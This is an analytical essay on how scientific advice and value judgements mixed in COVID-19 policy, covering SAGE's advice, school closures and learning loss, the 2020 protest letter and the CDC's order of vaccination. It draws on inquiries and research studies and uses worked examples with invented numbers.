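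Many of the hardest decisions were what Birch calls mixed judgements, which depend on both scientific facts and values. One was whether to begin with strict measures and relax them, or begin with a few and add more. SAGE described this decision as political in a paper of 26 February 2020, but Birch points out that it was only partly political. It depended on which sequence would control the virus better, which is a question for epidemiologists, and on how bad it is to restrict people's freedom more than turns out to be necessary, which is a value judgement.

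Neil Ferguson told MPs in March 2020 that SAGE "does not recommend policy". The wording Birch collected shows that this became less accurate as the month went on.

| Date in 2020 | Wording | Type of advice |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Using only some of the possible measures "might be the preferred outcome for the NHS" | Light, with a hint of preference |
| 4 March | SAGE "has not provided a recommendation" on which measures to apply | Light |
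| 5 March | "The science supports" isolating cases and their households | Borderline |
| 9 March | "Implementing a subset of measures would be ideal" | Heavy |
| 16 March | SAGE sees "clear evidence to support additional social distancing measures" | Borderline |
| 16 March | SPI-M-O, the modelling subgroup, agrees that a strategy including school closures "should be followed as soon as practical" | Heavy |
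| 18 March | The evidence "now supports implementing school closures on a national level" | Heavy in effect |

The advice changed in content as well as wording. In early March, SAGE favoured mitigation because it feared that suppression in spring would lead to a worse wave in autumn. On 16 March, the day of the Imperial College report, the modellers endorsed suppression. SAGE had known for weeks that demand for hospital beds could exceed supply, so Birch thinks the main change was that advisers began to take repeated school closures seriously, after previously considering them too radical.

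The phrase "the science supports" leaves out the judgement that a lower peak is worth the burden on isolated households. Ministers left out the same judgement when they said they were following the science.

### When advisers may tell ministers what to do

Birch thinks advisers should normally keep to light advice, because heavy advice creates an accountability gap. Advisers make the important value judgement, but voters cannot remove them. Ministers can be removed, but the only reason they can give for the decision is that they trusted their advisers. He argues that advisers may nonetheless recommend a specific policy in a grave emergency if:

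1. they justifiably believe that it is the best available way to avert a terrible outcome;
2. presenting it neutrally among other options would not reliably lead ministers to adopt it; and
3. the outcome would be bad enough to override their other duties, including the duty to support democratic accountability.

Birch believes that the advisers who called for suppression in mid-March met all of these conditions. The stakes were high enough, with hundreds of thousands of lives at risk. The requirement of a justified belief is more troublesome, because SAGE also thought it was preventing a disaster when it gave its advice of 5 March. Birch answers that this earlier belief was unjustified, because it depended on assuming that restrictions could last only 13 to 17 weeks and that no vaccine, treatment or effective contact tracing would arrive in time.

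That is a fair criticism, but Birch's rule would have been hard to apply at the time. Advisers who hold an unjustified belief usually think it is justified, so the rule would permit firm instructions from any group that was confident enough. It could have permitted a firm instruction to hold back on 5 March as easily as one to suppress the virus on 16 March. A mistake in that period had serious consequences because the virus was spreading quickly. Later modelling, which Birch cites, estimated that 20,000 to 28,000 people in England had caught it by 2 March and around two million by 23 March.

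Ministers may also misunderstand neutral advice, or understand it and disagree. Misunderstanding was a real danger. Vallance wrote in his private notes in July 2020 that Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". But advisers can deal with that by speaking more plainly. They can say "Unless you close the schools this week, hospitals will run out of intensive care beds", which is hard to misread and doesn't recommend closing them. If ministers understand the warning and still think closing schools would do more harm than good, advisers who instruct them to do it are trying to override a judgement that voters elected ministers to make. Birch relies partly on the possibility of disagreement, since he says there was no strong reason to expect ministers to make the same mixed judgements as their advisers.

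Birch's best evidence that light advice can fail comes from September 2020. SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of five measures, including a circuit breaker and the closure of bars and restaurants, and said they would need to adopt a package. Ministers took only one of these, advice to work from home, and combined it with milder measures. Infections kept rising until the government announced a second lockdown at the end of October. Birch argues that if SAGE had recommended the whole list, ministers would have had to accept it or visibly ignore their own advisers.

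Birch may be right, but the tier system suggests that clear advice is not always enough. Vallance and Whitty warned that even the strictest tier's minimum measures would not stop infections from growing where they were rising fast, and ministers went ahead anyway. The warning was private, though, and Birch's argument depends on the public seeing when ministers ignore their advisers. Much of the pressure on ministers would therefore come from publishing the advice, whether or not advisers phrased it as an instruction.

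Birch's proposal is more persuasive because he also asks advisers who recommend a policy to say under what circumstances the government would seriously regret it. In early March, SAGE would have had to warn that holding back could lead to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths if a vaccine or effective contact tracing proved feasible. Ministers would then have had to decide whether to accept that risk, and could later have been asked why they did. Without such a warning and an open statement of the value judgement, an explicit recommendation in an emergency lets ministers say that they followed the science instead of defending a decision of their own.

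### Honest brokers and open advocates

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He illustrated them with a visitor who wants to know where to eat:

- A pure scientist offers general information, such as research on nutrition, without considering the visitor's decision.
- A science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, such as which restaurants are nearby.
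- An issue advocate argues for a particular restaurant.
- An honest broker sets out the range of restaurants, perhaps including some the visitor had not thought of, and leaves the choice to the visitor.

Pielke considers all four roles legitimate. He objects to what he calls "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists argue for one option while claiming only to report the science. This narrows people's choices without their knowing it. He thinks an arbiter is most useful when people share a goal and facts can settle what to do, as when everyone in a building wants to know whether a tornado is approaching. When people's values conflict, he thinks honest brokers and open advocates are more useful.

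SAGE's remit made it a science arbiter, but an arbiter needs clear questions, and ministers often hadn't decided what they wanted. In late February SAGE acted more like an honest broker by setting out several combinations of measures, although it left out prolonged suppression. It came close to hidden advocacy when it used the phrase "the science supports", because a reader could not tell which value judgement lay behind the preference. Nothing suggests that SAGE meant to mislead anyone. Presenting a menu of options, as Hallett recommends, would make future SAGE groups more like honest brokers. Pielke thinks this role suits committees better than individuals, because a committee can include people with different views.

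David King, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, founded Independent SAGE in spring 2020. Some of its members also advised the official SAGE. According to Ball, King worried that the public could not see how SAGE reached its conclusions and that journalists could not properly challenge Vallance and Whitty. An earlier inquiry into mad cow disease had concluded that chief scientists needed to be able to give their advice in public, but King thought that in 2020 they were appearing under the supervision of ministers.

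Independent SAGE soon went beyond making scientific advice public and became an issue advocate. In July 2020 it called on the government to pursue "zero COVID", which meant eliminating the virus from the United Kingdom rather than keeping infections at a manageable level. It was open about the policy it wanted, but its name could suggest a neutral second opinion on the same science. Whether elimination was feasible was an empirical question, but deciding how much people should give up to achieve it was a value judgement.

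It helps if some scientists argue openly for policies, because people can judge an argument better when they know what its author is trying to achieve. Advocates can also raise options that official advisers neglect, as the government's modellers neglected lockdowns in early March. Scientists outside government have less reason to guess what ministers will accept. When qualified scientists publicly argue for different policies, ministers find it harder to pretend that the science left them no choice.

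Official advisers have less freedom, because ministers may stop confiding in someone who campaigns against them. But they can be too cautious. The Government Office for Science argued that its chief scientist, Whitty and SAGE would have overstepped their role if they had objected to Eat Out to Help Out after ministers approved it. They might have overstepped by demanding that ministers cancel the scheme, but not by telling them that it would probably increase infections, because a scientific adviser's job is to give that kind of empirical advice.

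Some official advisers who had been reluctant to recommend policy argued in autumn 2020 for stronger measures, such as a circuit breaker. One interviewee in *How did UK policy making in the Covid-19 response use science?* described writing one-page summaries and policy papers to convince ministers that the country was back where it had been in late February and early March. The advisers made much of their case inside government, where the public could not weigh it against ministers' reasons for refusing.

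## School closures

On 18 March 2020, five days before the first lockdown, the UK government announced that schools in England would close to most pupils. Hallett found that the vast majority of children were not at risk of serious harm from COVID-19, and that the UK's governments closed schools to protect the adult population. Deciding how much schooling children should lose to protect their teachers and grandparents was a value judgment.

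### Who closed schools, and for how long

Other governments had access to much the same research and made different choices.

| Place | Spring 2020 | Winter 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Closed in mid-March; nurseries and younger classes back from 15 April | Closed again around Christmas; youngest classes back on 8 February |
| Sweden | Open for pupils up to about 16; older pupils online | Older pupils online again from December; some lower secondary schools partly online |
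| England | Closed to most pupils after 20 March; some year groups back from 1 June | Closed again on 5 January; back on 8 March |
| Los Angeles and San Francisco | Closed from March | Online until April 2021 |

Denmark began reopening its schools on 15 April, the first country in Europe to do so. It taught pupils in small groups, with many lessons outdoors, and infections continued to fall. But Denmark had recorded only about 300 deaths by the time it reopened schools, less than a third as many per head as the UK. England had far more virus in circulation, so it could not assume the same result.

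Denmark's original closure also involved the kind of claim that critics of "follow the science" object to. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen told the public on 11 March that the authorities recommended the closure. An expert group that reported to parliament in January 2021 found that the decision was political and that the national health authority had not recommended it.

Sweden, whose expert agencies are unusually independent of ministers, kept schools open only for younger pupils, although it is the usual example of a country that did not close them. Many of those pupils still missed lessons because the authorities told anyone with symptoms to stay at home. In the United States, about 13,000 local school districts made most of the decisions, so in autumn 2020 some children went to school every day while others in the same state had not been in a classroom since March.

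### What governments knew about the risks

In February 2020, nobody knew how much children spread the virus. *Ninth Witness Statement of Professor Sir Christopher Whitty* (Whitty, 2025) describes a call on 11 February in which officials noted that children made up only 1% to 2% of known cases. If children rarely caught the virus, closing schools would achieve little. But they might have been catching it so mildly that nobody noticed, in which case they could be driving the epidemic. Officials needed antibody tests to find out, and didn't have them yet. They also had reason to worry about the children themselves, because influenza, which British planners had prepared for, is especially dangerous to the very young.

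On 16 March, SAGE still regarded school closures as one of the less effective single measures. It warned closures could spread the virus to more vulnerable people and keep health workers at home. By 18 March, when it changed its advice, it thought London could run out of intensive care beds by early April.

SAGE's modellers expected the restrictions of 16 March to bring R to around 1, and estimated that closing schools would cut it by a further 10% to 20%. The effect of a cut that size depends on the starting R. A 15% cut lowers an R of 2.4 to 2.04, which still has infections doubling about every six days, but it lowers an R of 1.1 to 0.94, and the epidemic shrinks. If the earlier restrictions had already brought R to 0.9, infections would have fallen with schools open, and if R was 1.3, they would have kept rising even with schools closed. The modellers said they did not know how likely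 closures were to make the difference between a growing epidemic and a shrinking one.

The risk to children became clear first. By November 2020, according to Hallett, SAGE was describing it as typically very low. In *Deaths in children and young people in England after SARS-CoV-2 infection during the first pandemic year* (2021), Clare Smith and colleagues found that the virus had killed 25 children in England in that year, or about two in every million.

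The best evidence on the risk to staff comes from Sweden, because teachers of 15-year-olds there went to work while teachers of 17-year-olds taught online. Jonas Vlachos and colleagues compared the two groups in *The effects of school closures on SARS-CoV-2 among parents and teachers* (2021). Teachers in the open schools were about twice as likely to catch the virus, and their partners' odds of infection were 29% higher. Parents of children in the open schools had 17% higher odds of infection than parents whose slightly older children stayed at home. In England, the Office for National Statistics reported in January 2021 that teachers had not died of COVID-19 at a higher rate than other people of the same age and sex. These findings are compatible because a teacher can face extra risk in the classroom and still be safer than a bus driver, and because English schools had been closed to most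 pupils for part of the period.

Schools added more to the wider epidemic where more virus was already circulating. Amy Falk and colleagues (2021) followed 17 schools in rural Wisconsin where nearly all pupils wore masks. Of 191 infections among 5,530 pupils and staff, they traced only seven to spread within the schools, although they did not routinely test people without symptoms. Dan Goldhaber and colleagues, in *To What Extent Does In-Person Schooling Contribute to the Spread of COVID-19?* (2021), compared districts in Michigan and Washington State and found no detectable effect of in-person schooling on spread where local infections were low, but signs of one where they were high.

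England closed its schools for a second time in January 2021, when infections were very high. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the more transmissible Alpha variant had spread rapidly in late 2020, and governments did not act until infections were critical. Many primary pupils went back for a single day, 4 January, before their schools closed. Tes reported that Boris Johnson told the Inquiry schools had proved "terrific reservoirs" of the virus.

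### What pupils lost

One of the cleanest early studies came from the Netherlands, where primary pupils sit national tests twice a year. In 2020, those tests fell just before and just after an eight-week closure. *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), by Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen, compared the progress of about 350,000 pupils with progress in the three previous years. Pupils fell short by about three percentile points (0.08 standard deviations), or a fifth of a school year, which is roughly how long the schools were shut. The loss was up to 60% larger for pupils whose parents had less education. The Netherlands had excellent broadband and a short closure, so most countries could expect larger losses.

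Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The average learning loss was 0.14 standard deviations, or about 35% of a year's learning, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 44th. Poorer pupils lost more.

These figures reflect everything that happened to children in the pandemic, including illness and parents losing work. American studies come closer to isolating the effect of remote teaching, because they can compare districts that made different choices in the same year. In *Pandemic Schooling Mode and Student Test Scores* (2023), Rebecca Jack and colleagues compared districts within the same local area across 11 states. The share of pupils passing state maths tests fell by 12.8 percentage points on average between 2019 and 2021,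 but the fall was 13.4 points smaller in districts that taught fully in person than in those that taught remotely.

*The Educational Consequences of Remote and Hybrid Instruction during the Pandemic* (Goldhaber et al., 2022) used test scores from 2.1 million pupils. Pupils who attended in person for nearly all of 2020–21 lost about a fifth of a year's learning in maths, while those who stayed at home for most of the year lost about half a year's. The maths gap between richer and poorer schools did not widen where schools taught in person, but it widened elsewhere because high-poverty schools were more likely to go remote and lost more when they did. Districts did not choose between remote and in-person teaching at random, so some of the difference may reflect other hardships in the places that stayed remote.

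Sweden's results are mixed. *No learning loss in Sweden during the pandemic*, by Anna Eva Hallin and colleagues (2022), found no decline in early reading. But on PISA, the OECD's international test, Swedish 15-year-olds' average maths score fell by about 20 points between 2018 and 2022, while the OECD average fell by about 15. Most of those pupils were about 13 when the pandemic began and attended schools that stayed open.

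Recovery has been slow and unequal. In February 2025, the Education Recovery Scorecard, a project of researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth, reported that the average American pupil was still nearly half a grade level behind 2019 in maths and reading. The richest tenth of districts were almost four times as likely as the poorest tenth to have recovered in both subjects. In England, 65% of 11-year-olds met the expected standard in reading, writing and maths in 2019, 59% in 2022 and 62% in 2025. Closures cannot explain all of these losses, because American reading scores were slipping before the pandemic and fell again between 2022 and 2024, when schools were open.

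Test scores also don't measure all of the harm. In *How the Covid Inquiry forgot the children*, Cunliffe (2025) recalls the disaster planner Lucy Easthope saying she tried to warn officials that closures would change children's relationship with school long after the buildings reopened. The proportion of pupils in England who missed at least a tenth of their lessons rose from 10.9% in 2018–19 to 20% in 2023–24.

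### An exchange rate between schooling and deaths

An example with invented numbers shows where these findings enter a decision. Suppose a region has a million pupils and is considering closing its schools for ten weeks. Remote lessons would replace half of what pupils normally learn, so each would lose five weeks of a 40-week school year:

1,000,000 × 5 ÷ 40 = 125,000 pupil-years of schooling

Suppose also that closing would prevent 500 deaths. The break-even exchange rate is then:

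125,000 ÷ 500 = 250 pupil-years per death prevented

Whether someone should favour closing the schools depends on whether they would give up more than 250 pupil-years to prevent one death.

| Invented case | Pupil-years lost | Deaths prevented | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 125,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Children mix outside school anyway | 125,000 | 100 | 1,250 |
| Hospitals would otherwise run out of beds | 125,000 | 2,500 | 50 |
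| Poorer pupils' losses count double | 175,000 (weighted) | 500 | 350 |

The last row assumes that a quarter of pupils are poor and lose eight weeks each, while the rest lose four. The total loss is the same as before, but a judgment about fairness raises the break-even rate by 40%.

Two ministers could accept every estimate and still disagree under the starting assumptions if one were willing to give up 100 pupil-years to prevent a death and the other 500. Both would close the schools if doing so would prevent 2,500 deaths, and both would keep them open if it would prevent only 100. Evidence can therefore end some disputes between people with different values, but only when it favors one option strongly enough.

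A real decision would also have to account for factors such as abuse at home, parents' lost work, long COVID and the ages of the people who would die. If those people would otherwise have lived ten more years each, 250 pupil-years per death is equivalent to 25 pupil-years per year of life lost.

### The case for closing under uncertainty

In March 2020, governments did not know which row of such a table applied to them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that closing schools had a 20% chance of preventing 2,500 deaths and an 80% chance of preventing only 100. The expected number prevented is 0.2 × 2,500 + 0.8 × 100 = 580, which gives a break-even rate of about 216 pupil-years per death prevented. A minister willing to give up 250 pupil-years per death should close the schools, even though the closure will probably turn out not to have been worth it. Later evidence that schools spread the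 virus less than people feared therefore does not show that closing them was a mistake.

Delay could also have led to deaths, whereas a government that closed schools unnecessarily could reopen them in a few weeks. The people at risk often had no good way to protect themselves. For example, a teacher with a heart condition could not avoid pupils, and a grandmother could not avoid a schoolchild who shared her small flat. Whitty points out that parents and staff had these worries regardless of what the models implied about the wider epidemic, so keeping schools running normally in the first wave would have been hard anyway.

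SAGE's modellers had warned on 3 February that closures could backfire if grandparents ended up looking after the children, which complicates the argument about grandparents. Closures were also only partly reversible, because some children could not make up the lost time. Most importantly, uncertainty justifies a closure only while the uncertainty lasts. By the autumn, governments had evidence from Denmark, Sweden and their own schools, so they needed a different argument for closures.

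England closed its schools in January 2021, when infections were very high and vaccination had begun. Delaying an infection by two months could give a vulnerable person time to be vaccinated before being exposed to the virus. This is a much stronger argument for a short closure than for a long one.

Reopening also left some families with a hard choice. In a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, disabled people's organisations argued that children who were shielding, or whose relatives were, gained protection but had other needs go unmet because support at home was so poor. They also noted that some children developed long COVID after attending school without adequate information about the risk.

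### What the UK Inquiry found about children

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected the criticism that the March 2020 lockdown was wrong, but it criticised all four governments for not looking seriously enough at how closing schools would affect children's education and health. Cunliffe quotes its finding that ministers considered whether to lock down London "more carefully and at greater length" than whether to close schools. CRAE's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a briefing by children's rights campaigners, adds that ministers had limited evidence that closures would curb infections.

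According to BBC News' *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears*, the government began planning for closures only the day before it decided on them. Gavin Williamson, then education secretary, described a "discombobulating 24-hour sea change". Whitty, however, thought officials had made the possibility of closures clear to ministers in February. Both accounts can be right, since ministers could have known closures were possible and still not planned for them.

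No government in the UK assessed in detail how closing schools would affect children before closing them. Scotland's education secretary, John Swinney, said there had been no time. Wales had a legal duty to consider children's rights and still made no assessment. Hallett accepted that many decision-makers felt they had no time in March, but said they could have commissioned assessments earlier, or as soon as circumstances allowed. She thought the main value of assessments was in finding ways to reduce the harm, and did not claim that they would have kept schools open.

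Hallett's best example is the "rule of six", which limited gatherings to six people in autumn 2020. Scotland exempted children under 12, but England did not. An official explained that the government wanted "clarity and simplicity". Helen Whately, a health minister, wrote privately that an exemption would make a great difference to families and that there was no robust rationale for refusing one. A government could have made that exemption whatever its view on closing schools. Hallett recommended that the law in England require assessments of how decisions affect children's rights.

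Ministers also had a choice about which parts of society to close first. If contact between people has to stay under a limit, keeping pubs open leaves less room to keep schools open. Matt Hancock told the Inquiry that acting sooner in September 2020 might have avoided the January closure, according to Tes. He noted that schools had stayed open during the November lockdown and that R had still fallen below 1 until Alpha emerged. The NEU, a teachers' union that had called for tougher measures weeks before January, made a similar point in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 reports damning findings about government decision-making*.

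Williamson told the Inquiry that Johnson "chose the NHS over children", according to The Week's *Was shutting schools during Covid a mistake?* Johnson said he had been desperate to keep schools open. Williamson's phrase is unfair if closures were the only way left to keep hospitals running, since children need hospitals too. Unlike "following the science", though, it identifies the competing interests.

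More than 2,000 children and young people have described their experiences to Scotland's separate inquiry. The Orkney News' *A huge gap developed between those who engaged* (2026) takes its title from one account of remote learning. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard four weeks of evidence on children in autumn 2025. Its report on children is due in the first half of 2027, according to its *Inquiry sets out 2026 schedule*.

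### American guidance and local politics

In June 2020, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, urged schools to "start with a goal of having students physically present in school". This was normatively heavy advice in Birch's terms, but the Academy gave its reasons, citing evidence that children were less likely to become seriously ill and describing what they lost by missing school.

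President Trump then demanded that schools reopen and threatened their funding, and his administration cited the Academy in support. On 10 July, in a joint statement with the two largest teachers' unions and the school superintendents' association, the Academy called for science to drive decisions about reopening, and for health experts "to tell us when the time is best to open up school buildings". The Academy had not withdrawn its goal, but it was now asking experts to make a decision that also depends on how much risk teachers should bear and how much learning children should lose.

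The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, published its own appeal that month, *The Importance of Reopening America's Schools This Fall*. The New York Times later reported that White House officials had pressed the agency to play down the risks.

Local decisions about reopening schools in autumn 2020 followed party politics more closely than infections. Jon Valant of the Brookings Institution found this in the plans districts announced that July. Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger examined about 10,000 districts in *Politics, Markets, and Pandemics* (2020) and found that support for Trump and the strength of teachers' unions predicted whether schools opened in person, while local case rates made little difference. The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee have since criticised the closures on similar grounds.

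The link between local voting and school reopening decisions may partly reflect other differences between areas. Democratic areas tend to be more urban, with older school buildings, and surveys found Black and Hispanic parents more reluctant than white parents to send their children back. An elected school board may also reasonably respond to how local people weigh risk against schooling, but it could not then truthfully say that it based its decision on infection data alone.

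Under President Biden, the CDC issued a new strategy for schools on 12 February 2021. The agency said schools should be the last places to close and the first to reopen, which is a value judgment. It then tied in-person teaching to local infection rates. Where there were more than 100 new cases per 100,000 people in a week, as there were in most of the country, it advised middle and high schools to teach remotely unless they could strictly apply every precaution and had few cases. The cut-off was partly a judgment about how much risk was acceptable. The New York Post later published emails showing that the agency had adopted wording suggested by the American Federation of Teachers, a union, including a provision for teachers at high risk. Teachers had a legitimate interest in the guidance, but readers of the published document could not see whose priorities had shaped it.

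The strategy also asked schools to keep pupils six feet apart, which left many schools unable to fit a full class into a room. On 19 March, the CDC reduced the distance to three feet for most classrooms where everyone wore masks. Polly van den Berg and colleagues (2021) had just compared 251 Massachusetts districts and found no significant difference in infections between the two distances.

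## The 2020 protest letter and the order of vaccination in the United States

The health professionals who signed an open letter in June 2020 were more candid about their priorities than the CDC was in its 2021 school guidance. A Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May, and crowds were marching against racism while many officials still restricted funerals, church services and other gatherings. The letter, whose writers included many people at the University of Washington's Division of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, supported the marches on public health grounds.

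### What the signatories endorsed

KVIA's *Over 1,000 health professionals sign a letter saying, Don’t shut down protests*, a reprinted CNN report, includes the letter's full text. The letter begins with a protest on 30 April, when armed and mostly white demonstrators entered the Michigan State Capitol to oppose stay-home orders. Infectious disease doctors had publicly condemned that protest. According to the letter, the response to the new marches "must be wholly different".

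The letter argued that white supremacy was a lethal public health problem that predated COVID-19 and made it worse. Police were twice as likely to kill Black people as white people. Black Americans also had shorter lives, higher infant mortality and more severe cases of COVID-19, which the letter attributed to causes such as discrimination in healthcare and unsafe working conditions. It concluded, "we do not condemn these gatherings as risky for COVID-19 transmission", and called the marches "vital to the national public health". It added that this was not a permissive stance on all gatherings, and that protests against stay-home orders opposed public health measures and were rooted in white nationalism.

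The rest of the letter was practical advice. Protesters should wear masks, keep six feet apart where possible and stay with people they already saw regularly. Police should not use tear gas, which makes people cough, or hold protesters in crowded vans and jails. Officials should prepare for more infections in the days after a protest.

The letter described its 1,288 signatories as public health professionals, infectious disease professionals and "community stakeholders", so the total is not a count of epidemiologists.

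### The charge of inconsistency

In *Are Protests Dangerous?*, a New York Times report that July, Powell (2020) asked whether health advice now depended on whether people approved of the gathering, and wrote that many people thought it did. He quoted the essayist Thomas Chatterton Williams, who said the overnight reversal looked like "politicizing science". The Intercept's *The abrupt radical reversal in how public health experts now speak* (2020) complained that people who had shamed others for being in the street two weeks earlier were now shaming them for staying away.

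The experts had changed their recommendation, but the letter is poor evidence that they had changed their minds about how the virus spreads, since it anticipated a rise in infections. This need not be a contradiction, because a risk can be worth taking for one purpose and not for another. Someone might drive through a snowstorm to reach a hospital but refuse to do it for a party.

But the recommendation then depends on how much the purpose matters, and knowing about viruses gives nobody special authority to judge that. A person who had missed a parent's funeral had also given up something important. The signatories spoke as health experts when officials were asking people to believe such experts and follow their advice. Readers could easily mistake the judgment about the marches for the same kind of statement as the advice on masks.

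FAIR's *Corporate Media Team With Trump to Disparage Public Health Experts* accused the Times of casting doubt on the signatories' intentions. But the objection to the letter doesn't require bad faith. The signatories were open about their values, so the letter was not what Pielke calls stealth issue advocacy. Their mistake was to present a judgment about which causes justify a risk as if it followed from their professional knowledge.

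Epidemiologists at Harvard's Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics handled the same question better. They wrote that protests could multiply the opportunities for transmission, but that they would not discourage the protests because they thought protest was necessary to change policing and healthcare. They kept the two claims separate, so a reader could accept the epidemiology and still reject the political judgment.

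### Racism as a health risk, and the risk outdoors

Defenders of the letter replied that racism is itself a health problem. In The BMJ's *There is no stopping covid-19 without stopping racism* (2020), two doctors working on the American pandemic response described being told to "stay in our lane". They answered that racism is part of their work because it kills their patients. KFF Health News' *Public Health Experts Who Support Of Protests On Race Grapple With Their* (2020) summarised a related argument, that the marches would bring long-term health gains worth the risk.

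This reply is only partly empirical. Researchers can measure the gap in health between Black and white Americans and have good evidence of it. That evidence doesn't show that the marches would narrow the gap enough to make up for the infections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the marches would cause 1,000 deaths from COVID-19 and had a one in ten chance of leading to reforms that prevented 500 deaths a year. The expected benefit would be 50 lives a year, so it would take 20 years to offset the deaths. With a one in two chance, it would take four years. The letter included no such estimate, and an infectious disease specialist is not especially qualified to make one.

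Many marchers would have considered the calculation irrelevant because they were demanding justice. That is a good reason to march, but it is a moral and political reason rather than a medical one, even if it is described as a health benefit.

The other reply was the empirical claim that people marching outdoors in masks ran less risk than people crowding indoors without them. The early evidence was encouraging. ASCP's *Epidemiologists Expected COVID-19 Surge Following Protests, But Have Not Seen It Yet* (2020) reported that New York had still not seen the expected surge by the start of July. But a city's case count cannot show that no one caught the virus at a march. Other residents may have stayed at home to avoid the crowds, which would have lowered infections elsewhere.

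If the outdoor argument is right, it distinguishes the marches from the protest inside the Michigan capitol. It also supports allowing church services and protests against lockdowns if they are held outdoors with masks. The letter distinguished between gatherings by their cause, so the outdoor argument defends the marchers better than it defends the letter.

### Who should be vaccinated after health workers

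Six months later, the United States had to decide who would get the first vaccines. Scientific American's *What Science Can and Cannot Do in a Time of Pandemic* used this as an example of a value judgment that science cannot make. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of mostly medical experts that meets in public, advised the CDC on the decision.

Almost everyone agreed that health workers should come first, and the committee put care home residents alongside them in Phase 1a. The dispute was about who should come next, in Phase 1b. The candidates were 87 million other essential workers, over 100 million adults with high-risk medical conditions, and 53 million people aged 65 or over.

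On 23 November 2020, Dooling (2020) presented the analysis of the committee's work group in *Phased Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines*. Modellers had compared the effects of vaccinating each group next after health workers. If the vaccine prevented infection, starting with the over-65s would prevent about 0.5% to 2% more deaths, while starting with either of the other groups would prevent about 1% to 3% more infections. If the vaccine only prevented illness, starting with the over-65s would prevent 2% to 6.5% more deaths. The difference in deaths is larger in the second case because vaccinating younger people would then do nothing to protect the older people around them.

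The work group called these differences "minimal" and concluded that ethics and practicality might decide the order. The percentages are empirical estimates, but calling the differences minimal is a value judgment. If the percentages are shares of the deaths that would otherwise occur, they amount to 500 to 6,500 lives per 100,000 such deaths. The work group also found that the timing of vaccination, relative to the rise in cases, mattered more than the order, which is a better argument.

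### How the work group scored the groups

The committee published its ethical principles on the day of the meeting. *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Ethical Principles for Allocating Initial Supplies* (McClung, Chamberland and colleagues, 2020) listed four: maximise benefits and minimise harms, promote justice, mitigate health inequities, and promote transparency. Transparency applied to the whole process, and the work group scored each candidate group on the other three principles, as well as on science and implementation.

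| Criterion | Essential workers | Adults with high-risk conditions | Adults 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Science** | +++ | +++ | +++ |
| Values of the target group | + | ++ | +++ |
| Feasibility | ++ | + | ++ |
| **Implementation overall** | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Maximise benefits, minimise harms | +++ | ++ | +++ |
| Promote justice | +++ | ++ | ++ |
| Mitigate health inequities | +++ | + | + |
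| **Ethics overall** | +++ | + | + |

The work group proposed putting essential workers in Phase 1b and the other two groups in Phase 1c. According to ACIP (2020), all 14 voting members agreed with the choice for Phase 1b, and the minutes record equity as one of the reasons.

This format let outsiders see that the three groups had received the same score for science and that the workers ranked ahead because of ethics. Outsiders could also check the scoring, some of which is hard to defend. People over 80 had died of COVID-19 at more than 40 times the rate of people aged 35 to 54, but the identical science scores did not show this difference.

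The way the work group combined its scores also mattered. For implementation, every group's overall score equals the higher of its two scores. For ethics, it equals the lowest of three, so older adults' +++, ++ and + became a single +. Dooling's slides gave no rule for combining the scores. Counting each plus as one point and weighting the three main criteria equally shows how much the result depends on the way scores are combined, although the work group did not say it used this method.

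| Rule for combining scores | Essential workers | Adults 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| As presented | 8 | 7 |
| Lowest score throughout | 7 | 6 |
| Average throughout | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Highest score throughout | 8 | 9 |

The score for inequities depends on what equity means. The work group noted that racial and ethnic minorities made up a disproportionate share of workers in many essential industries and were under-represented among people over 65. That is a reason to start with workers if equity means giving minorities a fair share of early doses, but the answer is less obvious if it means preventing deaths among them. McClung and colleagues reported that Black Americans over 65 were being hospitalized with COVID-19 at 3.3 times the rate of white Americans of the same age. The philosopher Peter Singer later argued in Project Syndicate that giving priority to people over 75 would mean fewer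 deaths, both among disadvantaged minorities and overall.

### The public objections

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, said in The New York Times' *The elderly vs. essential workers* (2020) that the priority should be older people if the goal was to save the most lives, or essential workers if it was to reduce infections. Some health policy experts objected on empirical grounds that the first doses would be too few to slow the virus much and would do more good protecting the frail.

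Yglesias (2020), in *Give the vaccine to the elderly*, argued that vaccinating by age was simple and fair and would save the most lives. The president of a union representing 1.3 million grocery and food workers also thought older people should go before his members. The Rev. William Barber, a co-chair of the Poor People's Campaign, took the other side, saying that "we cannot once again leave poor and low-wealth essential workers to be last". Hot Air's *The elderly vs. essential workers* (2020) quotes his remark from the Times.

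Others questioned the category of essential workers. The official list covered nearly 70% of the workforce, and researchers had found that the workers on it had roughly the same demographics as American workers in general. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that a committee trying to reduce inequities should not count teachers as essential workers, because they were often white and had degrees and middle-class salaries.

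The Spectator's *Should skin color decide who gets the vaccine first?* mocked the idea that recipients' skin colour mattered more than their risk of dying. This exaggerated the role of race, since a white bus driver and a Black bus driver would have been in the same phase. But each group's racial makeup did affect its score.

### The December vote

By 20 December, the work group had changed its proposal. Phase 1b would now consist of people aged 75 or older and about 30 million "frontline" essential workers, such as police officers, teachers and grocery staff, who had to work close to other people. People aged 65 to 74, younger adults with high-risk conditions and the remaining essential workers would follow in Phase 1c.

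A second *Phased Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Dooling, 2020) presented the new order as a balance between keeping society running and preventing illness and death. The compromise addressed many of the objections, but the plus signs were gone, and outsiders could no longer see how much weight each consideration had carried.

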